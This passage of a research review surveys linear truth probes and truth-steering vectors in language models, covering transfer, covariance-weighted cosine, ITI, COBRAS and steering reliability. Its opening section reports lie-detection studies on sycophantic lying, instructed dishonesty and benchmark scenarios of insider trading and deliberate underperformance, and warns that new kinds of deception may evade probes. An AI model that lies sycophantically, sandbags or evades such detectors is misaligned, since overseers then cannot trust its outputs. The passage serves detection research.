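They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again after a message in which a supposed expert favoured one answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the expert's. In the matching honest case, the expert favoured the original answer and the model kept it. The labels therefore depend on the model's first answer, which may be wrong.

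The data for expectation-inverted lying consisted of True-False sentences placed after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. True sentences violate that instruction, so they were labelled as lies, and false sentences were labelled as honest. Three existing benchmarks added scenarios about insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the main model tested, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement also transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rate false statements as more honest than true ones.

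The labels are reversed for expectation-inverted lying, so a probe that detected literal truth regardless of the instruction would score close to 0. These probes scored 0.55, so the instruction must have changed the hidden states enough to disrupt the signal the probes relied on.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So one direction works for all of them, even though training on a single dataset doesn't find it. This direction can't represent literal truth alone, because it has to rank true sentences above false ones in ordinary text and below them after the instruction to be dishonest. The training data also covered every kind of lie in the test, so we can't tell from this result whether the probe would catch a new kind. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade it.

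### A cosine that takes the data into account

Plain cosine similarity weights every dimension equally, but in Ying and colleagues' data, most of the variation lay in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the other dimensions with little effect on their scores.

They therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

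Here Σ is the covariance of the hidden states for true and false examples together, whereas the linear discriminant uses the within-class covariance. The formula gives the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those examples.

Take w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1), and suppose the two dimensions are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The plain cosine is 0, because 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. The weighted cosine is

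(100 − 1) / (√101 · √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98.

Four hidden states with exactly these variances show what this means in practice:

| Hidden state | Score from w_A | Score from w_B |
|---|---|---|
| (14, 1) | 15 | 13 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 3 |
| (−2, −1) | −3 | −1 |
| (−14, 1) | −13 | −15 |

The two probes are perpendicular but rank the examples in the same order. Their scores depend almost entirely on the first dimension, and the probes differ only in how they weight the second, which barely varies across the examples.

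Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine between the transferred probe and the target dataset's own probe accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false examples in the new dataset, divided by the standard deviation within a class. With balanced classes and normally distributed scores,

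AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the new dataset's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, the weighted cosine is approximately

cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²).

| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both quantities level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. This held for three models and several layers, and also for probes that classify gender or perform other language tasks, with R² always above 0.93. The near-linear relationship is therefore a general property of linear probes, not specific to truth.

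The weighted cosine explains transfer only in a limited sense. A probe will work if its scores closely match those of a probe that works, but this doesn't tell us why the model arranged its hidden states that way. The weighted cosine also can't predict transfer to an unlabelled dataset, because computing it requires a probe trained on that dataset's labels. For mean-difference probes, its R² was only 0.79.

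### Are the reported directions really orthogonal?

Azizian and colleagues used the plain cosine to conclude that truth directions are mostly orthogonal across tasks. Some of their low cosines may reflect differences in dimensions that hardly affect the scores. But they measured transfer directly with AUROC, so the failures of transfer don't depend on the cosine. Where a probe trained on trivia was near chance on mathematics, its weighted cosine with the mathematics probe would probably be low too. Their finding that no weighted sum of six probes matched the target dataset's own probe doesn't depend on a cosine either.

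In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case where the plain cosine misleads. They computed mean differences from ARC-Challenge science questions, MMLU biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most pairs had cosines between −0.17 and 0.17, which they took as evidence that models keep separate subspaces for different kinds of correctness.

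In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, however, the ARC direction helped on the biology questions even though it was nearly perpendicular to the biology direction. Choosing the answer with the highest score along the ARC direction was 20 points more accurate than choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. The biology direction itself gave no improvement, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to having only 10 to 30 noisy examples per MMLU subject. The same noise would also lower the cosine between the two directions, so they may be more alike than they appear.

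The evidence for a separate TruthfulQA direction is stronger. In the three smallest models, the ARC direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while a direction computed from TruthfulQA improved it by 38 to 45 points. However, the TruthfulQA direction may partly detect the wording of popular misconceptions.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) also reports nearly perpendicular mean differences for TruthfulQA and two dialogue datasets. In its data, the mean difference accounts for less than 3% of the total variance, so the plain cosine between two mean differences poorly predicts how probes built from them would score the same examples.

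### Removing general directions, then specific ones

Comparing probes can't show that a broad direction and a narrow one exist in the same hidden states. Ying and colleagues tested this by removing directions in two stages:

1. They trained a probe on all kinds of data together and removed its direction from every hidden state. For a direction v of length 1, this replaces h with h − (v·h)v. They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process, which gave a series of perpendicular general directions.
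2. With the general directions gone, they did the same for each kind of data separately.

Between these stages, the researchers also removed directions shared by some kinds of data but not all. The first general direction was at least 85% accurate on every kind of data, and the next few also worked broadly. The directions from the second stage were accurate on their own kind of data but mostly near chance on others.

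These results support the coexistence of broad and narrow directions, but the number of directions found is weak evidence of how many underlying features there are. A logistic regression direction usually doesn't line up with the difference between the class averages, so removing it leaves part of that difference in the data, where the next probe can pick it up. One feature could therefore produce several perpendicular probes. When Lee and colleagues removed the difference between the class averages instead, a single step lowered the AUROC within a dataset from 0.93 to 0.50, which is chance.

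The narrow directions may not all represent truth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, so a direction that works only on statements about fiction might detect a pattern in how Gemini words false ones. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may contain such cues. In a steering test, though, most of the narrow directions slightly improved the tested model's answers to factual questions, while the general direction made them slightly worse.

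### Erasing one kind of truth

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions shared by only some kinds of truth. They erased one kind at a time with LEACE, a method that changes hidden states as little as possible while making a label impossible to predict linearly. They then retrained probes on every kind and tested the transfer again.

Probes for the erased kind of truth fell to chance accuracy, as intended. Probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on their own data, so none of them had depended entirely on the erased directions. But they now transferred to some kinds of truth and failed on others, and the pattern depended on which kind had been erased. These results fit neither a single truth direction nor a fully separate direction for each kind. Erasing a single direction would have damaged the probes for every kind, while erasing one of several separate directions would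 have left transfer between the other kinds unchanged.

Ying and colleagues also fitted a model in which every group of domains can have its own subspace. In this model, a probe's above-chance AUROC is the sum of its reliance on the subspaces that the training and test domains share. In the best fit, subspaces shared by three to six domains had the most weight, more than the subspace shared by all domains or those used by only one.

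The fit's assumptions favour shared subspaces. It penalises each subspace by its size, so one used by six domains gets the same penalty as an equally large one used by a single domain. The selective failures after erasure are more direct evidence because they don't depend on the fitted model.

### How training for chat changes the directions

Sycophantic lying and ordinary falsehood seem to become more separate during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. The directions for the two were also less similar in the chat models.

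Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the size of the change depends partly on how they trained the probe. They suggest the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Post-training could also cause the change and the increased sycophancy independently, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

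### Why would a model learn a truth direction?

These experiments find directions in trained models but don't explain why training would produce them. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that they arise because false statements tend to appear near other false statements. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

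They tested this with artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and that subject's attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is truthful improves the prediction of the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The benefit is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. Even so, a transformer with one layer learned to separate true from false sequences at ρ = 0.99. In a simplified version of the model, the mechanism works as follows:

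1. The model memorises which attribute belongs to each subject.
2. Attention adds together contributions from the first subject and its attribute. If they match, parts of these contributions cancel, which leaves a shorter hidden state.
3. Normalisation divides the hidden state by its length. A shorter state therefore gets a larger boost, and the model predicts the second subject's stored attribute more confidently.

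After normalisation, a linear probe can separate true from false sequences. In the trained model, memorisation took fewer than 1,000 training batches, while the linear separation appeared only after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for signs of the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B. The right answer to a factual prompt was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that only copies the pattern of its context would do the same.

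Their evidence from real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled "certain-false" occurred together about twice as often as chance would predict. But this label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, which can be accurate, so it doesn't identify false statements.

The theory also doesn't settle whether one truth direction works for many kinds of fact. The artificial data contained a single relation between subjects and attributes. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on ordinary factual sentences, they again used one relation at a time and left generalisation between relations to later work. The mechanism compares an attribute with a memorised one, so it doesn't explain why a probe trained on definitions would also work on logical inferences.

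## Does steering learned on one dataset improve answers on another?

Steering vectors computed from one set of factual questions sometimes raise a model's multiple-choice scores on another set by several points. In other tests, they barely change accuracy or lower it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the vectors come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and a model can score higher on TruthfulQA without recalling more facts.

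Whether steering appears to improve answers on another dataset depends a lot on how researchers score them. In a multiple-choice test, researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to a list of answers they supply. In free generation, the model has to produce the answer itself. Steering can make a listed right answer more probable than a listed wrong one even though the model would give a third answer in free generation.

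If accuracy on a new dataset stays the same, steering has neither helped nor hurt overall, but it may still have changed individual answers. For example, if a model answers 600 of 1,000 new questions correctly with and without steering, the steering may have had no effect, or it may have corrected 50 errors and introduced 50 others.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed the method (ITI) that later studies use as a baseline. They had noticed that a probe on LLaMA-7B could tell true TruthfulQA answers from false ones with accuracy about 40 points higher than the model's when it wrote its own answers. This comparison favors the probe, which only has to judge a supplied answer. TruthfulQA averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so always answering "false" would be right 56% of the time.

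ITI acts on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Each head adds its own vector to the hidden state. The method has five steps:

1. Pair each of the 817 questions with each of its reference answers, which gives 5,918 texts labelled true or false.
2. Record every head's output at the last token of each text. Train one linear probe per head on four-fifths of the texts and measure its accuracy on the rest.
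3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes. In LLaMA-7B the best head reached 83.3%, while many were near chance.
4. For each of these heads, compute the mean difference between true and false answers and scale it to length 1. Call this direction θ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
5. While the model writes, shift the head's output x at every new token:

x' = x + α·σ·θ

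The strength α is therefore the size of the shift in standard deviations. If a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 along θ and α is 10, the shift has length 2. A fixed matrix then maps the head's output into the residual stream, so the vector ITI adds to the hidden state at a given layer is the same for every question. ITI is a form of additive steering, limited to directions that the chosen heads can write to.

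Li and colleagues chose K and α by trying a range of values. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, ITI raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. They then tested the directions learned from TruthfulQA on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU in multiple-choice form. Scores rose on all three, but by less than on TruthfulQA. This was early evidence that truth steering could transfer, but the model is now several generations old.

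Steering can also work at heads other than the ones ITI selects. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked heads with a non-linear encoder instead of a linear probe. Their top 48 heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely overlapped with ITI's. Across the models they tested, steering at their heads improved TruthfulQA results by an average of 20% relative to ITI. They also report that their heads worked on two further datasets without new training. One of these, CLUTRR, has questions about family relations described in a story, so it doesn't test recall.

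### Why gains on TruthfulQA need not be gains in recall

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a TruthfulQA question about where on Earth the sun literally never shines. Llama 3.1 8B answered "The North Pole" without steering. With the paper's method, COBRAS, its answer began "Nowhere", which is right. A model could get this question right just by becoming more likely to reject the premises of questions, which would not help it name the author of an obscure book.

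The truth score alone can mislead because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so researchers also judge whether each answer is informative and usually report a combined score. COBRAS normally steers more gently when the hidden state already points in the truthful direction, but Dalili and colleagues also tested a variant without this feature. On Llama 3.1 8B, truthful answers rose from 45% without steering to 82% with this variant, but informative answers fell from 98% to 52%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 43% to 34%.

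Even the combined score can rise for reasons unrelated to correcting errors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, tested ITI on six instruction-tuned models. These are two of their results:

| | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no steering | 85.3% | 73.2% | 58.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ITI | 86.1% | 90.9% | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, no steering | 93.7% | 63.0% | 56.7% |
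| Llama 2 7B, ITI | 95.7% | 54.9% | 50.9% |

On Gemma, the combined score rose by 18.5 points while the truth score barely changed. Most of the gain came from informative answers replacing evasive ones, so the model may have been giving facts it had previously left out. On Llama 2, the truth score rose slightly and the combined score fell. In Wang, Li and colleagues' breakdown of the answers, uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0% to 45.1%, while refusals dropped from 36.5% to 30.6%. This conflicts with their explanation that refusals caused the fall in the combined score.

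### Multiple-choice gains on other datasets

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, repeated the transfer test on the chat version of Llama 2 7B and compared ITI with a method of their own. ITI steers every token, including those in answers that were already right. Their method steers only when an answer seems to be going wrong:

1. After each new token, probes on the selected heads estimate the probability that the answer is untrue.
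2. If the average estimate passes a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens.
3. The model writes them again with steering, which is stronger the higher the estimate was.

The deletion matters because the probes often detect a problem only after the model has written the false claim. When Cheng and colleagues left this step out, the combined TruthfulQA score fell from 80.6 to 62.1, below the unsteered model's 66.5.

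The transfer test used only probes and directions from TruthfulQA and scored the other datasets with MC2, the percentage of the listed answers' total probability that goes to the true answers.

| Test dataset | No steering | ITI | Backtracking method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 51.1 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| Natural Questions | 49.5 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| TriviaQA | 61.2 | 66.5 | 67.6 |

ITI gained about as much on Natural Questions (7.0 points) and TriviaQA (5.3) as on TruthfulQA itself (6.1), which is some of the best evidence that truth steering can transfer to factual questions. The backtracking method did better than ITI on all three datasets, but its lead shrank from 9.4 points on TruthfulQA to 2.8 on Natural Questions and 1.1 on TriviaQA, so most of its advantage was specific to TruthfulQA.

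The test is too narrow to support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that the TruthfulQA vectors capture "general real-world truth features". MC2 can rise without changing which answer the model prefers, for example if the true answer's share of the probability goes from 60% to 70%. The candidate answers are also fixed in advance, so the scores don't measure what the model would write if asked the question directly.

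Cheng and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA show that multiple-choice scores do not reliably predict scores for written answers. Contrastive activation addition raised MC2, a multiple-choice score, from 51.1 to 52.8 but lowered the combined score for written answers from 66.5 to 60.0. When they fixed the strength of their own method instead of adapting it to each answer, MC2 fell from 66.6 to 62.1 but the written score rose from 80.6 to 82.1. The settings that worked best for one score were also not the best for the other.

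Scores for written answers also vary between laboratories. ITI raised the combined score from 66.5 to 76.1 in this study but lowered it from 56.7 to 50.9 in *IDEEA*, although both used a chat version of Llama 2 7B and the same pair of automatic judges. The unsteered models differed greatly, giving 67% truthful answers in one study and 94% in the other. The prompt is a likely cause, since Wang, Li and colleagues put six solved examples before each question. Cheng and colleagues multiply the overall rates of truthful and informative answers, whereas *IDEEA* counts answers that are both, but this difference doesn't explain the disagreement. In this study, 94.5% of ITI's answers were truthful and 80.6% were informative, so at least 75% were both, which is still well above the unsteered model's score.

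### Transferred steering can lower accuracy

In 2026, Dalili and colleagues fitted eight steering methods, including ITI and contrastive activation addition, on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on Natural Questions and TriviaQA with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Accuracy fell with several methods, most noticeably on Natural Questions.

This test also supplied the candidate answers, which made it easier than free generation would be. Each question came with its accepted answers and one wrong one, and the model scored a point if it gave the highest probability to an accepted answer. Many TriviaQA answers have several accepted forms, and the model scored if any of them was more probable than the single wrong answer, which helps explain why the unsteered Llama scored 87%.

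Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict with the earlier gains, but there are too many to isolate one cause. Cheng and colleagues measured how a chat model divided probability among the answers, while Dalili and colleagues measured which answer base models ranked first. Dalili and colleagues also tuned the strength of several methods for the best results on TruthfulQA, and weaker steering might have done less damage on other datasets.

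### A gate that withholds steering

COBRAS computes a new direction for each hidden state, towards the states recorded for true answers and away from those recorded for false ones. It also has a gate that withholds steering from prompts unlike the training data. The gate measures how unfamiliar a prompt's last hidden state is, relative to the TruthfulQA examples. It then finds r, the share of TruthfulQA prompts that are more familiar than this one, and multiplies the steering strength by

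g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p)),

where p is a setting between 0 and 1. With p = 0.7, a prompt that ranks as less familiar than 60% of the TruthfulQA prompts gets full steering. One that ranks as less familiar than 85% gets half, because 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, and one that ranks below all of them gets none. COBRAS computes g once per prompt and keeps it for the whole answer.

Raising p lets more steering through. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

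| Setting | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 67.1% | 87.0% | 48.7% |
| p = 0.6 | 62.1% | 66.9% | 86.6% | 49.7% |
| p = 0.7 | 63.6% | 65.6% | 86.8% | 49.5% |
| p = 0.8 | 65.4% | 62.9% | 86.0% | 48.1% |
| p = 0.9 | 66.3% | 60.3% | 84.5% | 43.6% |

As the gate let through more steering, TruthfulQA scores rose and accuracy on Natural Questions fell at every step. Mistral's accuracy on Natural Questions also fell, but by less (from 64.6% to 62.7% at p = 0.9). Qwen's accuracy on the other datasets did not change at any setting, probably because the gate let through almost no steering. Across the three models and four settings, steering never improved accuracy on Natural Questions, and its only gain on TriviaQA was 0.1 points.

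Dalili and colleagues suggest that COBRAS's gains "transfer with minimal disruption" to related question answering. Disruption is clearly minimal at low values of p, but the gains on these two datasets are negligible. The gate also limits what the test can show. At p = 0.7, Llama received on average 50% of the full steering strength on Natural Questions, 31% on TriviaQA, 7% on GSM8K and none on MMLU. Its unchanged accuracy of 61.6% on MMLU therefore doesn't show that the steering itself is harmless.

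Results without the gate show how much harm the steering could do. The next table covers four methods on Llama 3.1 8B. ODESteer moves the hidden state in small steps and recomputes the direction after each one. SphericalSteer rotates the hidden state towards the mean difference. The first figure in each cell is without a gate, and the second is with a simpler gate that Dalili and colleagues added to all four methods. This simpler gate uses the prompt's distance from its nearest neighbours among the false training answers.

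| Method | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 61.0% / 58.6% | 15.8% / 48.9% | 59.8% / 61.6% |
| ODESteer | 62.5% / 58.2% | 20.4% / 49.5% | 60.4% / 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5% / 61.7% | 1.0% / 47.3% | 45.5% / 61.6% |
| COBRAS | 68.1% / 63.6% | 1.3% / 47.7% | 48.5% / 61.6% |

Without the gate, COBRAS had the best TruthfulQA score but answered almost no GSM8K problems correctly. With the gate, all four methods scored within about 1.5 points of the unsteered model on GSM8K, but lost 1.8 to 4.5 points on TruthfulQA. Most of the protection of GSM8K accuracy therefore comes from the gate, which any of the four methods can use. This makes the main comparison on Natural Questions and TriviaQA uneven, because only COBRAS used the gate there.

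A gate also needs careful calibration. For the nearest-neighbour version on Llama, raising the threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile of distances cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%. Differences in prompt format also make it easier for the gate to tell datasets apart. The GSM8K and MMLU prompts contained solved examples, unlike the TruthfulQA prompts, while the Natural Questions and TriviaQA prompts used the same instruction as TruthfulQA. On Llama, the original gate distinguished MMLU prompts from TruthfulQA prompts perfectly, but its AUROC for Natural Questions was 0.84. The gate is least selective on ordinary factual questions, where the effect of steering matters most to someone trying to improve recall.

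### Small effects on SimpleQA

Ying and colleagues used directions from several datasets instead of relying on TruthfulQA. They tested them on Llama 3.1 8B with a checked version of SimpleQA, which is closer to a test of recall. They matched each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, taken from another question, so a person's name competed with another person's name. For each question they computed

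d = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

with and without steering. A positive change in d means that steering favoured the right answer.

They used their two-stage removal procedure to get a general direction and 14 specific ones, each for one kind of data. The specific directions raised d by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. But the specific direction for sycophantic lying did more harm than the general one. The general direction may have done badly partly because it also carries information about sycophancy.

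These changes are very small. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If the two answers were equally probable, the right one's share of their combined probability rises from 50% to 51.2%. If the wrong answer was twice as probable, the right one's share rises from 33.3% to 34.5%, so the wrong answer remains more probable. The general direction would lower the right answer's share from 50% to 48.3%.

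Steering also had the least effect on the questions the model was most likely to get wrong. Ying and colleagues sorted the questions by how strongly the model favoured the right answer before steering. The effects were minimal in the lowest tenth, where the model tended to favour the wrong answer. In the highest tenth, the specific directions raised d by about 0.10 and the general direction lowered it by about 0.11. A rise of 0.10 there might mean that the right answer goes from 100 times as probable as the wrong one to 110 times. Ying and colleagues describe this as reinforcing confidence in knowledge the model already has, rather than correcting its errors.

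The directions that helped mostly lowered the probability of the wrong answer and barely changed that of the right one, so a model steered with them is hardly more likely to write the right answer when it responds freely. The general direction raised both probabilities, but it raised the wrong answer's more. The wrong answers came from other questions, so they were often names or dates that the model was unlikely to give anyway. Pairing each right answer with the model's own mistake would make the test harder and closer to what someone correcting factual errors needs.

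## Why can steering succeed on its own dataset and fail elsewhere?

A steering vector can raise the average score on its own dataset while pushing the model the wrong way on many questions, so the gain can disappear on a different mix of questions. The vector may also depend on the format of its training questions, or average over training pairs that have little in common. The steering strength may work only on the dataset researchers tuned it on. No fixed vector can supply a fact that the model never learned. The evidence comes from open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and much of it concerns personality traits or word relations, not factual questions.

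### An average can hide opposite effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at how steering affects individual questions. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 multiple-choice datasets, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of these datasets ask about the model's personality, views or goals, and only TruthfulQA is a factual benchmark. For each question they computed

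L = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They define steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits L against the strength. A negative slope means that the vector favours the unwanted answer. With two options, L is also the logarithm of the odds of the wanted answer, so L = 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and L = 1 to 73%.

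The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on 36 behaviour datasets with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Steering lowered L for about a third of all questions, and for between 3% and 50% of questions in individual datasets.

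A change in the mix of questions can be enough to make a vector fail on new data. Suppose a vector has a slope of 2 on 70% of the training dataset's questions and −1 on the other 30%. The average slope is 1.1, which looks like a success. If a new dataset contains the same two kinds of question in the opposite proportions, the average is −0.1, even though the vector's effect on each kind is unchanged.

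Tan and colleagues tested transfer by keeping the questions and adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to show the behaviour or avoid it. For TruthfulQA, the sentence said that the model always responds truthfully, or always untruthfully. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt mostly stayed easy, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The two models also largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer (0.77 with the original prompt), so how easy steering is seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model.

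The measure of transfer was the transferred vector's slope divided by the slope of a vector trained on the new prompt, similar to how retained signal compares two probes. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but this relationship was weak. If it also holds between sets of facts, a vector trained on questions the model mostly gets right would transfer worst to questions it mostly gets wrong.

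### Vectors that depend on the question format

Some of the variation between questions came from their answer format. In the persona datasets, the wanted answer could be "Yes" or "No", and it could be labelled A or B. Tan and colleagues balanced the training pairs across these options so that differences between A and B cancelled out, but the slopes still depended on which options the wanted answer had. Models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes", while the favoured letter varied by dataset. These two factors explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

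Balanced training data can't remove this bias. It makes each letter equally common, but the model can still respond differently to the vector in the two cases. Correcting for a model's habit of choosing "A" doesn't help either, because the correction changes L by the same amount at every steering strength, so the slope stays the same.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested format more directly, though on word relations instead of factual questions. They used seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, and presented each as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. The models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in versions of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They built two kinds of vector by adding up the outputs of selected attention heads:

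- For a function vector, they chose heads that cause the right answer. They gave the model scrambled examples such as "House → Cold", replaced one head's output with its average from proper examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
- For a concept vector, they chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, whatever the format.

The top 20 heads from the two methods were mostly different, with at most four in common in any model. For the same relation, the function vector for open questions was nearly perpendicular to the one for multiple-choice questions.

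Opiełka and colleagues then tested the vectors on prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two examples of translation into French. In one prompt, the first relation was antonyms and the final word was "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to the antonym, "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability when the researchers added an antonym vector.

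| Format used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The French function vector promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet". The multiple-choice one promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter, so it reproduced the layout instead of giving the antonym. The effects of concept vectors varied less across formats, but were generally smaller when the formats matched. Concept vectors also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. A plain factual question has none, so they are not a ready-made solution for factual recall.

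Truth vectors are usually mean differences, not sums of head outputs, so the bracket is only an analogy for what might go wrong with them. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, contrastive activation addition raised a multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA but lowered the score for written answers. A similar problem would help explain this result, since part of the vector may relate to choosing between listed options.

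### Training pairs that point in different directions

A mean difference can always be computed, even if the training pairs' activation differences point in different directions. Suppose two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89 with each. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the cosine falls to 0.32. Both datasets produce a vector along the first dimension, but in the second dataset that vector is poorly aligned with each pair's difference.

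Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends the study with Eickhoff. It measures this agreement as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. The same was true of datasets whose two classes were better separated along the steering vector, measured as the gap between the class averages divided by the standard deviation within a class. All these datasets concern behaviour and personality. The thesis also compares only different datasets, always steering with the mean difference, so it doesn't imply that the direction that best separates the classes within one dataset is the best one for steering.

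Braun also tried to improve the vectors with seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included an instruction or five examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 when trained on different prompt types, but no type steered clearly better than the others. Prompts with instructions made the training pairs agree much more closely but didn't make steering more reliable, which suggests that agreement alone isn't enough for steering to succeed. A shared instruction may simply add the same difference to every pair, even if that difference has little to do with the behaviour.

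Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to true and false statements. They used six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets, including Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth. Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = |μ|² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative ones),

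where μ is the mean difference. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.86 on the five truth datasets, depending on the model.

Part of this correlation could arise simply because adding a longer μ changes the activations more at the same multiplier. However, on the persona datasets, the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than its separate parts did, though one model was an exception. The truth result is also limited because each data point is one dataset at one layer and there are only five truth datasets, so the correlation may largely reflect which layers are easy to steer.

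Both studies measured success on held-out examples from the training dataset, so a vector could pass these checks and still fail to transfer if the pairs in a new dataset share a different direction. There is some evidence that the direction for truthful answers varies even within TruthfulQA. In *IDEEA*, Wang and colleagues plotted the outputs of one attention head in Llama 2 7B and found that those for truthful answers formed several clusters. ITI's single direction moved the outputs for untruthful answers into only part of the region that the truthful ones occupied.

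### The same shift can look large or have no visible effect

Even if a vector has the same internal effect on two datasets, accuracy can rise on one and stay flat on the other. The belief-dynamics model of Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, helps explain this. They treat the model's answer as a choice between showing a behaviour and not showing it, and predict the log-odds as

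L = b + k·a + γ·N^c.

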